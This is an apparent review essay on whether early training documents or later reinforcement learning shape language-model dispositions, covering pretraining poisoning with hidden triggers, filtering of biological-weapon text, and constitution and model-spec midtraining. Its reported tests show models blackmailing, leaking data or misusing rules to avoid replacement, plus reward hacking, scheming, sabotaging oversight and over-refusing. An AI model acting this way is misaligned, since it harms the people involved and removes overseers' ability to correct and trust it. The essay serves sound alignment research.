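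Including safety data from the start of pretraining did not always produce the safest model. With ordinary text generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through gave the safest models both before and after safety tuning. After maths training, starting at 20% did best, although the researchers' descriptions differ on whether starting at 0% was about as good. With the tag-avoiding search, starting at 0% was best at all three stages, probably because the search depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that link had longer to form. But against adversarial strings optimised to break each model, the later starts did better even with the search.

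As in the study by Tice and colleagues, the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of quantity. The model that started on safety data 60% of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for the model that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. That seems right, but separating the two effects would take an experiment that gave every model the same number of safety tokens at different times.

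The delayed models also weren't trained on raw harmful text before their safety training began. The experiment therefore tests when to teach safety, and it can't show whether harmful text does more lasting damage early in training. Starting at 60% is also fairly early compared with Tice and colleagues' insertions in the last 1%.

The base model trained only on harmless text was the least safe of the four, which did agree with the earlier study. Maini and colleagues had found the same ordering after maths training, though their 5-point difference, taken alone, could have been chance. Both groups' explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful requests to learn how to respond to them.

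### Missing knowledge is not a disposition

Deleting text has worked much better when the goal was to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of technical terms and dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the final 50 billion tokens, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

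The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model answered 44% correctly and the model with the milder filter 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder version that didn't show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

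The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, for 10,000 update steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted all 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a post-training safeguard that the researchers tested for comparison.

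This effect of pretraining data is very durable, but it is weak evidence that early data permanently shapes behaviour, because a model needs a source for the facts it learns. If it has never seen a particular result in virology, training on maths or polite conversation won't supply it, and even an attacker needs documents that contain it. The attack also used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not very much in absolute terms, though they expect good data for a real attack to be hard to collect.

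A disposition doesn't depend on rare facts in this way. A model trained on billions of ordinary exchanges can answer questions about baking, so it can also attempt questions about poisons. Changing whether it attempts them takes little new information.

In an open-book test in the same study, the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models used it and did well. They had lacked the knowledge, but their training had not made them unwilling to use it.

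O'Brien and colleagues also tested this distinction on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with the toxic and harmful text removed. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was considerably more susceptible to examples of compliance in the prompt. They tentatively conclude that filtering can keep a model lastingly ignorant of precise facts but does much less to prevent tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. The conclusion isn't settled, because the models were small and the comparison mixes several variants, but it fits the modest, prompt-dependent benefit that Tice and colleagues got from filtering.

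### Planted behaviour

Pretraining data comes largely from the open web, where anyone can publish, so security researchers have asked whether an attacker could plant text that changes a finished assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this from pretraining through post-training. They trained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. They then applied SFT and DPO with data that taught helpfulness and safety.

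The researchers tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were meant to be triggered by a particular string of characters in the prompt: producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and complying with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was either a preference for one product over another or a false belief, such as California being larger than Texas.

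The gibberish, prompt leaking and altered beliefs all survived SFT and DPO. Compliance with harmful requests did not, although the trigger still made the 7-billion-parameter model produce incoherent text. The gibberish was especially robust, surviving even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the data. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present, but without it they were indistinguishable from clean models on the researchers' measure of gibberish.

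Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, a fairly lenient standard. They also measured most of the behaviours only after fine-tuning, so the share of the initial effect that survived cannot be calculated.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that an attacker needed to plant roughly the same number of documents at every size. The largest dataset was over 40 times the size of the smallest, so the planted documents could make up a far smaller share of it and still work. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

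Adding clean text does little to dilute planted text that teaches a triggered behaviour, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and so give the model no examples of responding to it normally. Most post-training data doesn't contain the trigger either, so there is little reason to expect post-training to remove the behaviour.

A similarly small number of stories about well-behaved AI would not necessarily give a model a good character, because those stories compete with everything else the model reads about how assistants and people behave, and then with post-training examples on the same subject. A triggered behaviour has almost no competition, so it can survive in full without changing how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

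The effects of planted text can survive post-training without a trigger, as the altered beliefs did. But those beliefs were narrow ones about particular products and places, and ordinary chat training contains little that would correct them. A trigger doesn't guarantee survival either. The safety data presumably didn't contain the trigger for harmful compliance, but it contained many harmful requests followed by safe answers, and these were apparently enough to overcome the planted behaviour.

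Planting false text also doesn't always work. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite scientific papers to include false biology, then added them near the end of pretraining, hoping to make their filtered models harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers sometimes improved the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that because each paper was rewritten separately, the errors didn't teach the models a consistent false belief.

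Both poisoning studies concern text that chatbots produce. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether planted text can lead an agent to carry out an action after it has completed agent training.

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, and SFT and DPO largely removed only one of them, complying with harmful requests. That behaviour is also the closest of the four to everyday conduct, because assistants regularly receive such requests and developers train them to refuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, the early documents and the later safety tuning both taught refusal, and the effect of the early documents lasted through maths training.

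## The case that early documents steer how later training generalises

Post-training mostly shows a model what to do in particular situations, and a set of examples usually fits several explanations of why. For example, an assistant that refuses to help a user read a colleague's private email might care about the colleague's privacy, be following a rule about unauthorised access, or be avoiding anything that could embarrass its developer. Each motive produces the same refusal, so the examples don't favour learning one over another. The difference only matters later, such as when the model is working as an agent and could read someone's email without breaking a rule or embarrassing anyone.

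Demonstrations like these fit more than one motive. On the steering view, earlier documents affect which one the model learns. To do this, the documents only need to make one explanation of the demonstrations easier to learn than the others, even if they don't create a disposition strong enough to survive post-training by itself.

Bayes' rule gives a more exact version of the argument. Let A and B be two possible motives and D the demonstrations. Then

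P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is how plausible A was compared with B before the demonstrations, and early documents can change it. If both motives predict the demonstrations equally well, the middle ratio is 1, so adding more demonstrations of the same kind changes nothing and the outcome depends entirely on what the model learned earlier. But if each new example is three times as likely under B, three examples are enough to put B ahead by 27 to 20, even if the documents favour A by 20 to 1.

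The Bayesian account is only an analogy, because neural networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule. But it suggests that early documents should matter most where later training is consistent with several motives, and lose influence quickly where it fits only one. It also suggests that the gap between two models with different early data can grow during identical post-training, which would give a retained share above 1. If later training only weakened the effect of early documents, the gap would stay the same or shrink.

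### Two sets of values from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, made the demonstrations ambiguous on purpose. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Their method is midtraining on synthetic documents that discuss the spec. The simplest experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers prepared chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie.
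2. They wrote two specs that explain these preferences differently. In one, the assistant values things that are affordable and easy to get. In the other, it values things associated with American culture.
3. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open base model from Meta, on documents about the affordability spec and another copy on documents about the pro-America spec.
4. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese transcripts.
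5. They tested both on subjects that the transcripts never mention.

The affordability model went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The pro-America model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the documents.

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents alone had taught each model a lasting value, with the cheese examples contributing nothing. They trained models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese examples. These models showed the intended value less often on new subjects than models trained on both the documents and the cheese examples. The cheese examples therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had attached to them, even though nothing in the examples concerns fashion or politics. The researchers found this pattern,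 which the steering view predicts, across four training runs per condition.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news article on the study, reports that the documents had the desired effect only when they explained the preference as a consequence of the value, not when the two merely appeared together. If the documents worked only by making affordability or America more prominent in the model's training data, that explanation shouldn't have mattered so much.

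The experiment's design also made steering about as easy as possible. The researchers knew what the later examples would be and wrote documents to explain them, and the examples were consistent with both values. Ordinary web text doesn't explain a fine-tuning set that a developer will write years later. The cheese result shows that documents can determine how a model generalises from ambiguous examples, but not how often text written for other purposes does so.

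### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment gave reasons for accepting being replaced. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't trust its own conclusion that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on documents about this spec, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on short, single-exchange conversations that followed it. These conversations involved no tools, so they looked quite different from the test.

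The average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba. The strongest comparison method, the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%. It used no documents and fine-tuned the models on conversations with written-out reasoning about the spec.

The documents improved on the best alternative by 43 points for Qwen2.5 and by 7 points for Qwen3. The 7-point difference still halved the rate, but fine-tuning on reasoning had already achieved most of the improvement for Qwen3.

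A further experiment suggests why. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, adding the documents reduced the number of examples needed for comparable performance by a factor of about 60 when the examples had no written reasoning, but only about 10 when they did. With enough reasoning examples, models with and without the documents both approached zero on the test, so it could no longer distinguish them.

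This result fits the argument from ambiguity. Written reasoning shows the model why the assistant acted as it did, which leaves less ambiguity for the documents to resolve. The result also limits how much we can expect the documents to add to a modern post-training run. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit might not hold up under large amounts of reasoning post-training, though they want harder tests before concluding this. Their comparison across amounts of data used only one training run per condition.

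All of these experiments use fine-tuning on examples as the later stage, and none includes reinforcement learning. The Decoder reports that the researchers acknowledge this gap.

In the agentic tests in *Model Spec Midtraining*, the Qwen models were trained on the documents after their original post-training and before the extra fine-tuning. One of the researchers explained in a forum discussion that the method normally starts from a base model, but that they used instruction-tuned models for these tests because they wanted to know whether the method would help with the kind of models people actually use. The result supports the claim that documents steer the training that follows them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether documents from before post-training would have had the same effect.

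A reader in the same discussion suggested another reason the order could matter. A model with no identity yet may learn the documents as a description of itself, but one that already has an identity may take them as what its developers want to see, and play along. The researcher replied that more realistic and varied documents should help, and agreed that a capable model might later recognise some of them as synthetic. The experiments don't test either possibility.

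### Rules are ambiguous too

A written rule can fit several purposes, just as an example can. The Decoder describes models that learned a spec containing only rules and then reinterpreted those rules to justify causing harm. In one case, a model treated its own deletion as the sort of irreversible action that a rule existed to prevent. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to protect people's ability to correct mistakes, but the wording also fits self-preservation.

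Li and colleagues measured how often this happened with different specs that shared the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values and reasons behind each rule, and a third broke each rule into many more specific ones to match the length of the version with explanations. They used the same number of document and fine-tuning tokens for each.

| Spec | Rule misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Rule misuse, Qwen3-32B |
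|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Both longer specs also reduced misaligned behaviour overall, so either kind of detail helps. Explanations prevented this failure more effectively, and on Qwen2.5 the difference was large.

According to The Decoder, concrete guidance in a spec worked better than general principles, such as telling the model to behave like an ethical human. This is some evidence against leaving the details to what the model has learned about ethics from human text, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model facing a problem humans don't face, such as being deleted.

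### Constitution documents and stories at Anthropic

Three days after Li and colleagues released their study, Anthropic described training its own models on similar documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. They wanted to stop the blackmail seen in tests of earlier Claude models. They attribute that behaviour largely to gaps in safety training that left the models acting on expectations learned in pretraining.

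Their evidence from chat training supports the argument from ambiguity, though it doesn't involve documents. They generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each with an unethical way for the assistant to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use it. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on those responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant made the same final choice in both sets, but the sets differed in how much it discussed its reasons.

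A much less obvious dataset of 3 million tokens produced a similar improvement. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, but the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Training on near-copies of the test took about 28 times as many tokens to match this result. The advice data also gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct.

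A developer can therefore supply the missing reasons during fine-tuning. Early documents are one way to make later examples less ambiguous, so they may be partly redundant when those examples already include good reasons. Li and colleagues' results with written reasoning also suggest this.

Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless found that documents helped. In their first experiment, they showed a pretrained model Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, and had it write stories about AIs that behave accordingly. They trained a base model on only 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on general chat transcripts. It was significantly less likely to misbehave in the tests than a model that had only the fine-tuning, even though the stories didn't target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

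This contrasts with the weak effect of fiction in the study by Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are presumably much more capable and may be better at applying a story's lesson elsewhere. Anthropic's stories were also about an AI making decisions according to a particular set of principles, whereas much of the fiction in the earlier study only added AI characters to existing books. Either difference could explain the contrast.

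The larger experiments combined stories with documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Rates kept falling as the researchers increased the dataset up to about 350 million tokens, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

Stories seem to account for a good part of the improvement. Adding about 12,000 of them (roughly 30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and related misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI character's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled criticism or stayed calm. The researchers hoped these would give the model a prior in which the assistant has something like good mental health. They don't know whether that theme is necessary or whether any stories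 about kind, ethical AIs would work.

These results don't clearly show steering. After training on the documents, the model was fine-tuned on general chat data, mainly to get it used to conversations. A simpler explanation is that the documents changed what the base model expected of an AI assistant and light fine-tuning left the change in place, as the lasting-mark view predicts. The 65% to 19% result doesn't distinguish this explanation from steering, but the cheese experiment does, because Li and colleagues also measured the effect of the documents without the relevant examples.

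Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Across their experimental models, those that recalled more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and were less likely to blackmail. However, more training on better documents could have improved both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can apparently learn a good deal about the character it is supposed to be without fully identifying with it.

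### What "persisted through RL" rests on

Kutasov and colleagues went further than Li and colleagues by following their models through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, meaning one from Anthropic's smaller range:

| Version | Constitution documents | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General chat and agent data, mostly harmless uses such as maths and coding |
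| Documents only | Yes | The same general data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality conversations about avoiding harm |
| Documents and values | Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

All four versions were then trained with reinforcement learning on a set of Anthropic's environments that target harmlessness. During the run, the researchers tested them for agentic misalignment, agreement with the constitution and general conduct. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that began more aligned "maintained that lead over the run", both in behaving well and in avoiding bad conduct.

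Only the comparison between the baseline and the documents-only version isolates the effect of the documents, because those two had the same fine-tuning. The other two versions had better conversations as well as documents. No version had the better conversations without documents, so it's impossible to tell how much of those two versions' lead came from each.

More importantly, the reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described. Anthropic chose harmlessness environments because it thought they were the most likely to reduce misalignment. A model that had learned from the constitution to avoid harm was rewarded for doing so, so nothing in the training pushed it to change.

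The lasting lead is informative because the reinforcement learning had the same aim as the documents and could have let the baseline catch up. But it may have failed to do so because it taught little about the situations in the blackmail test. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment post-training on a Haiku-class model, the rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and soon levelled off. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the company's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, whereas the blackmail test puts the model to work as an agent. If the run with the four versions had a similar weakness, the baseline had little chance to catch up on that test.

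Kutasov and colleagues write that the effect of the constitution documents not only persists through reinforcement learning but interacts positively with it, which would fit the steering view quite well. Rewards for refusing harmful requests in chat are compatible with several ideas about how an agent should behave when a company wants to replace it, and the documents favour one of them. If models trained on the documents learned more from the same rewards, that would be direct evidence of steering. A maintained lead is weaker evidence, because two models that improve by the same amount also stay the same distance apart. Reinforcement learning also improved recall of the constitution without improving scores on open-ended questions, and the researchers say they don't understand why.

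Changing the reinforcement learning itself also helped. In a separate experiment, the researchers took chat environments containing harmful requests and added longer system prompts and tool definitions, which were never useful for the task. Mixing these environments into training made the model improve noticeably faster on the misalignment tests. Early documents are evidently only one of several ways to make good behaviour in chat carry over to agents.

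Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". They don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) if its training environments encouraged it. They also say that fully aligning a frontier model will require a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. Their result is therefore compatible with the view that reward overrides early documents when the two conflict.

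Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials. This improvement can't be credited to the documents alone. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained directly on scenarios similar to the test, and from Opus 4.5 onward, Anthropic used the documents along with better conversations and a wider range of environments. *Teaching Claude Why* also warns that a perfect score on the current tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

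*"It's Just a Small Weapon"* (2026), from another group, combines these stages in one pipeline. It trains a model on constitution documents, then on constitution-based answers, and then with reinforcement learning in which a judge scores answers against the constitution. The trained model is a starting point for studying what happens when reward favours misbehaviour.

### The same recipe on Gemini

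McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce the approach and found it harder. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, they trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with certain good traits. They also fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits, mostly by giving advice on difficult situations.

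The researchers deliberately made the tests unlike the training data. In one, Gemini acts as a therapist and another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion. Another gives Gemini tools and a performance target that it can only meet by breaking a constraint. There were also agentic misalignment scenarios, and tests in which an auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait.

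Fine-tuning on conversations improved the results on all of these tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents improved most but not all of them, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning. General ability stayed about the same. This reasonably supports the claim that documents and demonstrations complement each other, though the demonstrations were more reliable.

Researchers at Google DeepMind spent weeks getting no benefit from the documents, and often found that training on them seriously damaged the model's abilities. Their early models could name the desired traits when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. That took much more work on the data, whereas in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments recall and behaviour improved together. The DeepMind documents that eventually worked described what a trait was, how it would appear and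 why an action displayed it. The researchers suspect that explaining how to trade one trait off against another also helped, but they didn't test these choices separately.

One of their failures shows how easily a model can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which the assistant did this. Each conversation was sensible, but nearly all of them called for a clarifying question, so the data fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". They fixed such failures by changing the training examples. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped, as did searching the dataset for patterns that occurred too often.

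Google DeepMind also found that agentic tests can mislead. Some of its training made the model worse at using tools, and a model that can't use tools can't leak data or sabotage anything, so it may appear to be refusing on principle. This was a particular problem when training started from a model that had already been post-trained. Li and colleagues started from such models in their agentic tests, so a loss of tool-use ability could explain some of the fall in misalignment there. It probably isn't the main cause, because The Decoder reports that the models' reasoning also changed. Before training on the documents, models often justified harmful actions by citing urgency or self-preservation. Afterwards, they acknowledged their own bias towards self-preservation and accepted human oversight.

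The Gemini experiments had no reinforcement-learning stage, so they don't test whether the effects would persist through one. This may matter less for Gemini than for other models, because another post in the series, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, finds that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. This finding surprised the researchers, and they don't extend it to other model families.

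### Later training that leaves nothing to steer

Steering depends on later training that is connected in some way to the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. OpenAI likewise found that the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning post-training. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that documents leave a lasting mark than with steering, since unrelated conversations and reasoning problems may contain few examples of conduct that the documents could explain.

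*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the steering view. Its documents gave the model a harmless explanation for reward hacking, namely that it helps developers find and repair flaws in their environments, but they didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the model later learned to reward hack. If documents determine what a model concludes from later examples, this model should have concluded that it was being helpful.

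## The case that heavy reinforcement learning outweighs early documents

Documents can only describe what an AI does, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own behavior, often over thousands of steps. On the third view, those rewards eventually determine how the model behaves. Early documents may still affect how it answers questions about AI, but they have little influence on what it does during a task.

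Tice and colleagues couldn't test the effect of heavy reinforcement learning, because their post-training used only imitation and preference training. In March 2026, Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2023 study of labelled text, and eight colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment that tested it. They trained a larger model on the same documents and gave it post-training close to OpenAI's own.

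### The same documents in a model the size of o4-mini

The researchers started from a pretrained model about as large as o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and made three versions of it. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, with no other text mixed in. The third version skipped this step.

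All three versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Afterwards they did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so ability can't explain any difference in their behavior.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of training steps or the compute, but the pipeline imitates the one it uses for models of this type. According to its system card, OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought (written-out reasoning). The post-training was therefore probably much heavier than in the original study.

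The released o4-mini also learned to reason about OpenAI's safety policies. The experimental models had no safety training, because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. Omitting it makes the results easier to interpret, since shared safety training can't explain why two models behave alike. But no developer would release a product trained this way, and the later training included few examples of conduct for the documents to influence.

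### How the effect shrinks with distance from the documents

The researchers tested the models on three groups of evaluations, each less similar to the documents than the one before. In every evaluation, the model reasons before it answers or acts.

| Group | Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Article and textbook questions | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, as in the original study |
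| Chat | Model Spec compliance | Following OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave |
| Chat | Production deception | Deceiving users, in real ChatGPT conversations selected because they reliably elicit deception |
| Chat | Alignment generalization benchmark | Showing concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs across 12 domains |
| Chat | Emergent misalignment | Giving harmful advice, false facts or insecure code, or making power-seeking statements |
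| Chat | Blackmail | Blackmailing a person who threatens to replace the model |
| Chat | Oversight sabotage | Removing safety checks that get in the way of an objective |
| Chat | Alignment questions | Giving misaligned answers to 150 questions about the model's goals and preferences |
| Agentic | Apollo scheming evaluations | Secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose |
| Agentic | Impossible coding tasks | Cheating on problems that have no honest solution |

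On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good-AI documents did best and the one trained on misaligned-AI documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out textbook questions. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the original study's models did.

Reinforcement learning didn't steadily close these gaps. As it continued, the untreated model and the model trained on good-AI documents scored the same or slightly worse. The model trained on misaligned-AI documents improved at first and then got worse again. It should have kept improving if each further step had removed more of what the documents taught.

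In chat, both models trained on documents scored at least as high as the one trained without them on every evaluation, and well above it on blackmail and the benchmark of difficult trade-offs. Which set of documents a model trained on usually made little difference, so good examples can't fully explain the gains. Scores also rose during reinforcement learning on every chat evaluation except blackmail. OpenAI concludes that more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on the chat and agentic tests.

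This is the best evidence for the third view, because the training rewarded correct maths and working code but not good conduct. But a higher score may not mean a better disposition, because a model that reasons better is also better at working out which answer a test's designers consider right.

On the agentic evaluations, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. The model with good-AI documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

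The original study had already shown a milder form of the same pattern. After post-training, the effect on personality questions mostly vanished, while the effect on closely related questions largely remained. It isn't clear which kind of distance from the documents matters most. An agentic test differs from a multiple-choice question in subject, format and length, and requires tools. The textbook questions change only the scenario, and the gap on them shrank but survived. A long task with tools, built on one of the documents' own scenarios, would show whether the format is the main obstacle.

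### Did reinforcement learning remove the effect?

OpenAI writes in its summary that the effects of the misaligned-AI documents on nearby tests "tend to disappear" after reasoning post-training. Two later papers, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and *Shallow Beliefs*, describe the result similarly. The multiple-choice results don't fit this description, because models that had completed the reasoning post-training still show a clear difference in the expected order.

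The results support only the claim that, after heavy reinforcement learning, the documents made no consistent difference on tests far removed from their content. They don't establish that reinforcement learning removed an earlier difference, because the documents may never have affected that kind of behaviour. Calculating how much of a difference survived post-training requires measuring it beforehand, and a model that has only learned to continue text can't do an agentic coding task well enough for that.

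There is also a theoretical reason to suspect this. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple mathematical model in which enough training overrides a starting tendency if another behaviour earns more reward. If the behaviours earn equal reward, the starting tendency matters a great deal. Training that rewards correct maths presumably neither rewards nor penalises blackmail, so a starting tendency towards blackmail could still matter afterwards.

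Cameron Tice, the first author of the original study, read OpenAI's results more favourably. Tice's main point was that a difference on tests close to the documents had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning. Tice also pointed to the improvement in chat, which was largest early in reinforcement learning, and to better results on the scheming tests whose subjects the documents covered more directly. Tice accepted that the documents hadn't improved results broadly across the scheming tests, and that descriptions may be harder to turn into good conduct in agentic settings. But the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and Tice was confident that better documents could do substantially more.

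Tice is right about the multiple-choice questions, but the chat results are weaker evidence of persistence. If the advantage was largest early and the untreated model's scores then rose, that model was probably catching up, which would make the documents redundant on those tests.

The point about the dataset is plausible. Anthropic's constitution documents and stories reduced blackmail, with gains up to about 350 million tokens, almost exactly the amount OpenAI used. So the number of tokens can't explain why one company's documents affected agentic behaviour and the other's didn't. The quality of the documents might explain it, but the later training might too. Anthropic measured the reduction after light fine-tuning on chat, and when it went on to reinforcement learning, it rewarded harmlessness.

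OpenAI's researchers caution that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, and that documents added earlier in training might have a more durable effect. They chose midtraining because it is easier to try safely than a change to pretraining, so developers are more likely to adopt it.

They also worry that training on documents about misaligned AI could make a model better at recognising evaluations, an effect OpenAI didn't control for. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere, so even the modest gains in chat could overstate the improvement.

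### Rewarding good conduct directly

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can set a model's dispositions without earlier training on synthetic documents. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, from health to engineering, along with criteria for judging the responses.

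The researchers trained one model with reinforcement learning in which these conversations made up 5% of the data. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but used only the standard data. The first model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, with 30 statistically significant improvements and three significant declines.

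In another version, the 5% was all health conversations, and the model still improved on evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. OpenAI had used such tasks in the agentic tests where the documents made no overall difference. The two experiments used different models and training, so they aren't a direct comparison of documents and rewards, but the change is strikingly large for 5% of the data on an unrelated subject.

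A further control kept the same conversations, which involved difficult ethical situations, but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. The improvement therefore depended on which responses were rewarded, and not only on practice with such situations.

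Some of the gain may come from extra caution. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained on the traits refused 24% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, which suggests that the average over all 53 overstates what users would notice.

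The researchers also tested how easily a prompt could undo the new behaviour. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the other model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt encouraging careful advice, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

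The difference was even larger after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The model trained on the traits lost 8 points on a general test of misalignment, while the comparison model lost 36. But the comparison model in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change, whatever it rewards.

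The experiment shows that rewards late in training can produce broad dispositions. It doesn't show how much rewards outweigh early data, because the researchers didn't vary the early data. They suggest that a model may learn many possible characters in pretraining and that reinforcement learning can then entrench one of them. This would help explain how rewards for honest medical advice could reduce cheating on coding tasks, but it would also mean that pretraining still has a substantial role.

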